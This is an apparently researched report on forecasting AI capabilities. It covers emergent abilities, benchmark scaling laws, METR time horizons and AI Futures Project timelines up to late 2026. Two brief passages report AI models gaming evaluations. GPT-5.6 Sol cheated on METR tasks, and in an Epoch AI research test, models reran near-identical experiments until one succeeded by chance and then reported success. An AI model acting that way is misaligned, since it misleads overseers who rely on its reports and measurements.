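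|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 11 | 2% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 6.6 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 3.6 | 37% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.9 | 61% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 78% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.5 | 88% | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of 20-token answers that are fully right stays near zero through the first hundredfold increase in compute, then rises to 61% over the next thousandfold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.03% success rate gets about one question in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

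Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

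This is a convincing account of the arithmetic results, but strict scoring often reflects what people need. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run, so the jump is real for someone who wants working programs. The argument is more useful as advice to forecasters to look for a quantity that already improves in small models and use it to work out when models will produce correct answers.

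That second calculation can be hard. Wei and colleagues had found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance. They could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### Scores plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

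This is good evidence that loss is a better measure of a model's progress than the model's size. On eight of the 12 question sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

The change at 2.2 did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. On the two exams, the probability the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until that point. The Brier score, another gradual measure, which penalizes confident errors, improved earlier, but to no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models had apparently learned to be less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

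So the choice of score explains some of the sudden gains, but not all. A forecaster with models at a loss of 2.3 would have seen only chance-level results on MMLU and no sign that they would soon rise. Like any loss, the figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. They add that there may be no more such turning points at larger scales.

### Advance forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

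Besides forecasting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast its performance on HumanEval. The researchers fitted a power law to the results of models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^−k

where C is training compute and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. They recorded the forecast before training finished. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one for which they published a chart, and they describe most of the others as almost as good. The main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

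This is impressive given the large gap in compute. But the method needs smaller models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore works worst on the hardest problems, which most resemble a new ability.

OpenAI also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". One example is a test of whether a model can judge that a bet was sensible even though it lost. Earlier models did worse on this test as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

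Meta's forecast for its 405-billion-parameter model, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), had two stages:

1. The developers trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. They fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the right answers to ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. For this they added results from the older Llama 2 models, which had trained with more compute.

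The large model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the new small runs. It did slightly better than predicted.

The Llama 2 results made the forecast easier, because the second curve did not have to be extended as far beyond its data. The choice of test also made it easier. GPT-4 had already scored 96% on ARC Challenge a year earlier, and near the top of an S-shaped curve even a fairly large error changes the predicted score only slightly. An error that turns a prediction of 50% into 38% would turn a prediction of 95% into 92%. ARC Challenge is also the only test for which Meta published such a forecast.

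OpenAI predicted the pass rate directly from compute, and Meta predicted scores from the loss on the test's answers. Neither used the loss on general text, which is the quantity in the Chinchilla formula. Their success shows that some scores are predictable, but it supports a forecast like the Direct Approach only indirectly.

### How many tasks are predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that found a regular relationship between loss and average performance. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores followed a straight line after the researchers transformed the loss. On the other 28, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, had no trend, or got worse as loss fell.

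The details of an experiment could change the pattern. On one set of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in the first study but improved smoothly in a second, which used a different number of answer choices and slightly different models. On a test of answering questions in conversation, which training dataset looked better depended on whether Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

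The 39% figure probably understates how predictable scores are. Sudden rises count as failures, although Meta's forecast successfully used an S-shaped curve. Some trends may also be missing because the models compared were too similar. On a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend across a narrow range of losses but did across a wider one. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome many of these problems. Their result is still strong evidence against assuming that any particular ability will improve in step with loss.

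Multiple-choice scores are only loosely linked to compute, partly because they also depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* reports that on ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the right answer's probability was taken as a share of the total for the listed options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how much probability the model will give each wrong option.

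The best recent evidence for predictability comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. These five show how much it varied:

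| Benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| LBPP (harder programs) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues also tried a two-stage method like Meta's on their own models. Its average error was between 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The errors from the two stages compound. If this holds more widely, forecasters would do better to extrapolate benchmark scores directly than to predict loss first.

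The test covered a 6.7-fold increase in compute, a much smaller range than OpenAI's or Meta's tests covered. Training compute grows that much in about 14 months at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI measured. The researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, and found that each task has a minimum amount of compute below which the fit is unreliable. The formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute, so a good fit over a small range of compute does not show that a model would eventually master the task.

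The Apple team's results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. The team used popular benchmarks, kept the training recipe fixed, and started each fit after models had begun to make progress. Scores may well be predictable under those conditions, even if scores on many other tasks change irregularly.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a more flexible method, a neural network trained to extend the accuracy curves of published models using their past scores and their losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. The network can therefore learn some of the irregularity, but it still needs earlier scores on the task it is forecasting.

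### When the training data or methods change

Loss predicts task performance best when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites research in which models trained on the same data and with equal losses had similar abilities, even if their architectures and tokenizers differed. *Predict before you train* reports a similar pattern in particle physics. Across 141 models, including five larger ones kept out of the original fit, models with lower loss were better at separating the particle events of interest from the background. But the physicists warn that this does not show that loss predicts performance on arbitrary new questions in physics.

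Models trained with the same compute can have different abilities if their training data differs. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on a general web dataset, scores on everyday knowledge improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested how well loss predicts which models from different developers perform better. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their performance on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by loss on web text was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

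The comparison is a hard test of whether loss predicts performance, because these models had received different further training after learning to predict text. But models built several years apart also differ in their data and later training, so a forecast that runs a decade ahead resembles this comparison more than an experiment that holds data and training methods fixed.

The relationship between compute and benchmark scores can change quickly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of published models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. The scores include the effects of any further training by developers. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period also fit the next period's models well, with a coverage error within two percentage points.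 On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so a forecast based on older models would have been too low.

Even the stable curves are limited evidence for a long forecast. Most of the periods lasted three months, and Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of compute it was fitted to. They checked whether the relationship stayed the same over time, but not whether it held for larger models.

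### How far the successful forecasts reached

The table converts each increase in compute into the time it would take if compute grew fivefold a year. The last row comes from a separate experiment by Patel and colleagues, who used early results from a training run to predict later ones.

| Source | Tasks | Increase in compute | Equivalent time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Short programs, without the 15 hardest | At least 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | Accurate for most groups, too high for the easiest |
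| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Grade-school science questions | 3,800-fold | 5.1 years | Slightly too low |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 common benchmarks | Up to 6.7-fold | 1.2 years | Off by 2.0 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues | Reasoning and knowledge tests | 18-fold | 1.8 years | About half the error of methods using loss or compute |

All of these tasks are short and have checkable answers. The two longest forecasts each covered one benchmark and one developer's models. The Direct Approach's paper-length threshold of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP is about 500,000 times the compute used to train the large Llama 3 model, and it concerns writing a scientific paper, which none of these tests measures.

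### Abilities that nobody has measured

Every successful forecast in the table used results that already contained some information about the task. When no model has yet shown an ability, all the scores are zero, and a curve that rises next year fits them as well as one that never rises.

In the worked example, a model at the starting level of compute gets practically no 20-token answers right and no 200-token answers right. Reaching the same success rate on the 200-token answers as on the 20-token answers requires a loss per token ten times lower, which takes about 2,000 times as much compute. A forecaster who saw only scores of zero on both tasks could not tell which one the models were closer to solving.

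Real tasks also differ in ways that an answer's length doesn't capture. A model may correct its mistakes, or one early mistake may ruin everything that follows. For some tasks, such as managing a research project, there is no agreed test, so there are no scores to extrapolate.

The levels at which other abilities appeared are a poor guide to when a new one will appear. The levels in Wei and colleagues' table span a factor of about 28,000 in compute, and their order doesn't match what people find difficult. Most adults can easily tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but models needed about eight times as much compute for this as for beating chance on exams in 57 subjects.

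Flat scores can also make people too pessimistic. When GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the word-meaning test, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and more compute.

Patel and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring how well a model predicts each step of an expert's solution, which can reveal progress before the model solves anything by itself. Combining several such measures raised the correlation with the true ranking of the 18 models from 0.36 to 0.81. But someone has to write the solution first, and the researchers chose how to combine the measures using tasks for which they already had scores. The result is also only a ranking, so it can show which of two models is closer to an ability but not how far away either is.

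## Progress since 2024 that pretraining loss does not record

The loss in the Chinchilla formula comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. When pretraining took nearly all of the training compute, a lower loss usually meant a better model. Since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which rewards models for correct answers, and from letting models compute for longer on each question.

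Repeated attempts and reinforcement learning can both help a model solve more problems without lowering its pretraining loss. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 5% of its attempts. If it makes 14 attempts and an automatic test picks out any correct program, it succeeds 51% of the time, and with 100 attempts it succeeds 99% of the time. Its loss on text stays the same because its parameters haven't changed. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters to favor answers that earn rewards, which can make the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

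### What reinforcement learning costs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a checker marks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a scaling law for this stage. The pass rate on mathematics problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

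pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points to that share.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run was a good predictor of the result at 100,000 GPU-hours. This was a twofold extrapolation, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs at least a thousand times smaller. The curve's ceiling also depends on the training recipe, so a curve fitted to one recipe is weak evidence of what a better recipe could reach.

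In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much computation these gains require. Raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much computation per answer. He estimated that getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and that a gain like the one between successive GPT generations would take a million times as much. Each GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. One reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens before it is told once whether its answer is right, while pretraining gives it something to learn from at every token.

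Ord thought developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, so he expected less progress from this source in the future.

Some evidence from 2025 fits his view. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had not brought very large jumps in ability. But progress has been faster in 2026. Better methods and larger budgets may have made up for the inefficiency, or estimates read off one company's charts may have been too pessimistic.

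### Computation while a model answers

Training is a one-time cost, but a developer pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much current models depend on such reasoning. The researchers tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and the length of question that models can handle, measured in human time, has doubled about once a year since 2019. With reasoning and tools, the older GPT-5 completed half of a set of software tasks that take people more than two hours, and the length of such tasks that models can handle has been doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but most of the recent growth seems to depend on models reasoning and using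 tools after they receive a question.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters needed a measure that includes all these gains, and many adopted the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. This length indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes to do them. The time horizon is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length.

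METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

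The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. If β is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Measured | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
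| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to more than 270 hours |
| November 2026 | Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. The November figures come from an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons now double every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.6-fold at the rate since 2019.

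### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

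Time-horizon measurements are weakest for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set had human completion times that were measured rather than estimated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November set includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

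The result for GPT-5.6 Sol has a different problem. The model cheated on some tasks, and METR (2026) found that the measurement depended heavily on how those attempts were counted. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the result is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops the attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lowest and highest figures are about 16 months of progress apart.

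Tasks that take people ten times as long are not always harder for AI systems by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has this flaw. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so a straight line on a chart may partly reflect the chosen scale.

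The most serious weakness of METR's tasks for forecasting is that they are self-contained and have answers that software can check. Models do much worse when people judge whether the work is usable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

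Some of that gap probably arises because METR's human times come from contractors who start with no knowledge of a project, while a company's own engineers know their code and would finish the same job faster. That can hardly explain the whole factor of more than 30. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so the benchmark trend may overstate how fast AI is improving at ordinary work as well as how capable it already is.

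### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. It can rank models that never took the same tests, and it can still measure progress when one benchmark becomes too easy. The best score in August 2026 was 161, but the units have no meaning outside the index.

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the models as they would a colleague, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong then tested the two models at the top of the index, and neither met the standard for an employee.

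### Turning the new measures into dates

A forecast from time horizons still needs a threshold, and so far people have chosen it by judgment. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon this would require from three years to one.

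The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and takes a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| One working year | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| Three working years | 7.2 | Early 2029 | Late 2030 |

Kokotajlo's change of mind amounts to about six months of progress at the current rate. This matters less than the bridge assumption that a model able to finish year-long programming tasks with checkable results could also do the rest of a programmer's job. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project itself said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

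That update relied more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the programmers. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach that point in spring 2028.

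Uplift is closer to what is being forecast, so its threshold is less arbitrary. But much of the evidence comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity, and people may overrate the help they get. If AI does a share s of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the uplift is 1/(1 − s), so an uplift of 2 means AI does half the work and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. Forecasting human-level AI from uplift requires assuming that AI will keep taking over the remaining work at the same pace, but the work people keep until last may be the hardest to automate.

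The group also uses the Capabilities Index, which brings back the older kind of forecast with benchmark scores in place of loss. The bridge assumption is that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index, and that some number of points amounts to replacing a researcher. In its August update, the group concedes that treating training compute as the only quantity that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

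### The forecast of November 2026

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, the earliest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

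The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7. Under the group's August model, the chance of a factor that high by November was less than 4%.

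| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, given a factor of 1.7 now | February 2027 |

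The methods agree fairly well but are not independent, since several use the same company's data or the same METR estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If the total was 1.3, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.2 from AI. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as the value for May 2026, so in that case there would have been almost no recent acceleration to extrapolate.

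Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A public experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), points the same way. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That 1.8-fold speed-up was on one task with a clear numerical goal, so it does not show how fast a whole company's research moves.

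### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts that continued the fast trend have been more accurate than cautious ones. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

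| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

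Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, though he was more optimistic than most. He blames two mistakes for making his forecast too late. He assumed a pace halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also underrated gains at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Cotra was also too cautious. In January 2026 she expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought that forecast was much too low, and the working-week horizon reported in November is about 40 hours. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%.

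These results support extrapolation, but mostly for benchmarks and revenue, where the trends were already visible. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Test scores have been rising faster, but the economy has not yet changed enough to meet definitions of transformative AI.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The leading models can complete many software tasks that would take an expert about a week, and they have solved nearly all of the FrontierMath benchmark. Todd recounts that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem was about 2054.

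Models are much weaker at tasks whose answers nobody can check quickly. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

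AI research matters most to the forecasts because they predict that AI will speed up its own development. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong starting method and 3,000 GPU-hours each. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

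Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques. Summarizing the test, Owen and Bye (2026) add that both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, then reported the results as a success. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the published method in training but still could not match it.

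The test covers only one invention, and it sets a high bar because the human method was good enough to publish, unlike most ideas that researchers try. A team of people given one attempt and the same computing budget might also have failed. But the models fell short even when they had the answer, so coming up with ideas was not their only problem. To replace its researchers, a company would also need models whose reports it could trust without redoing the work.
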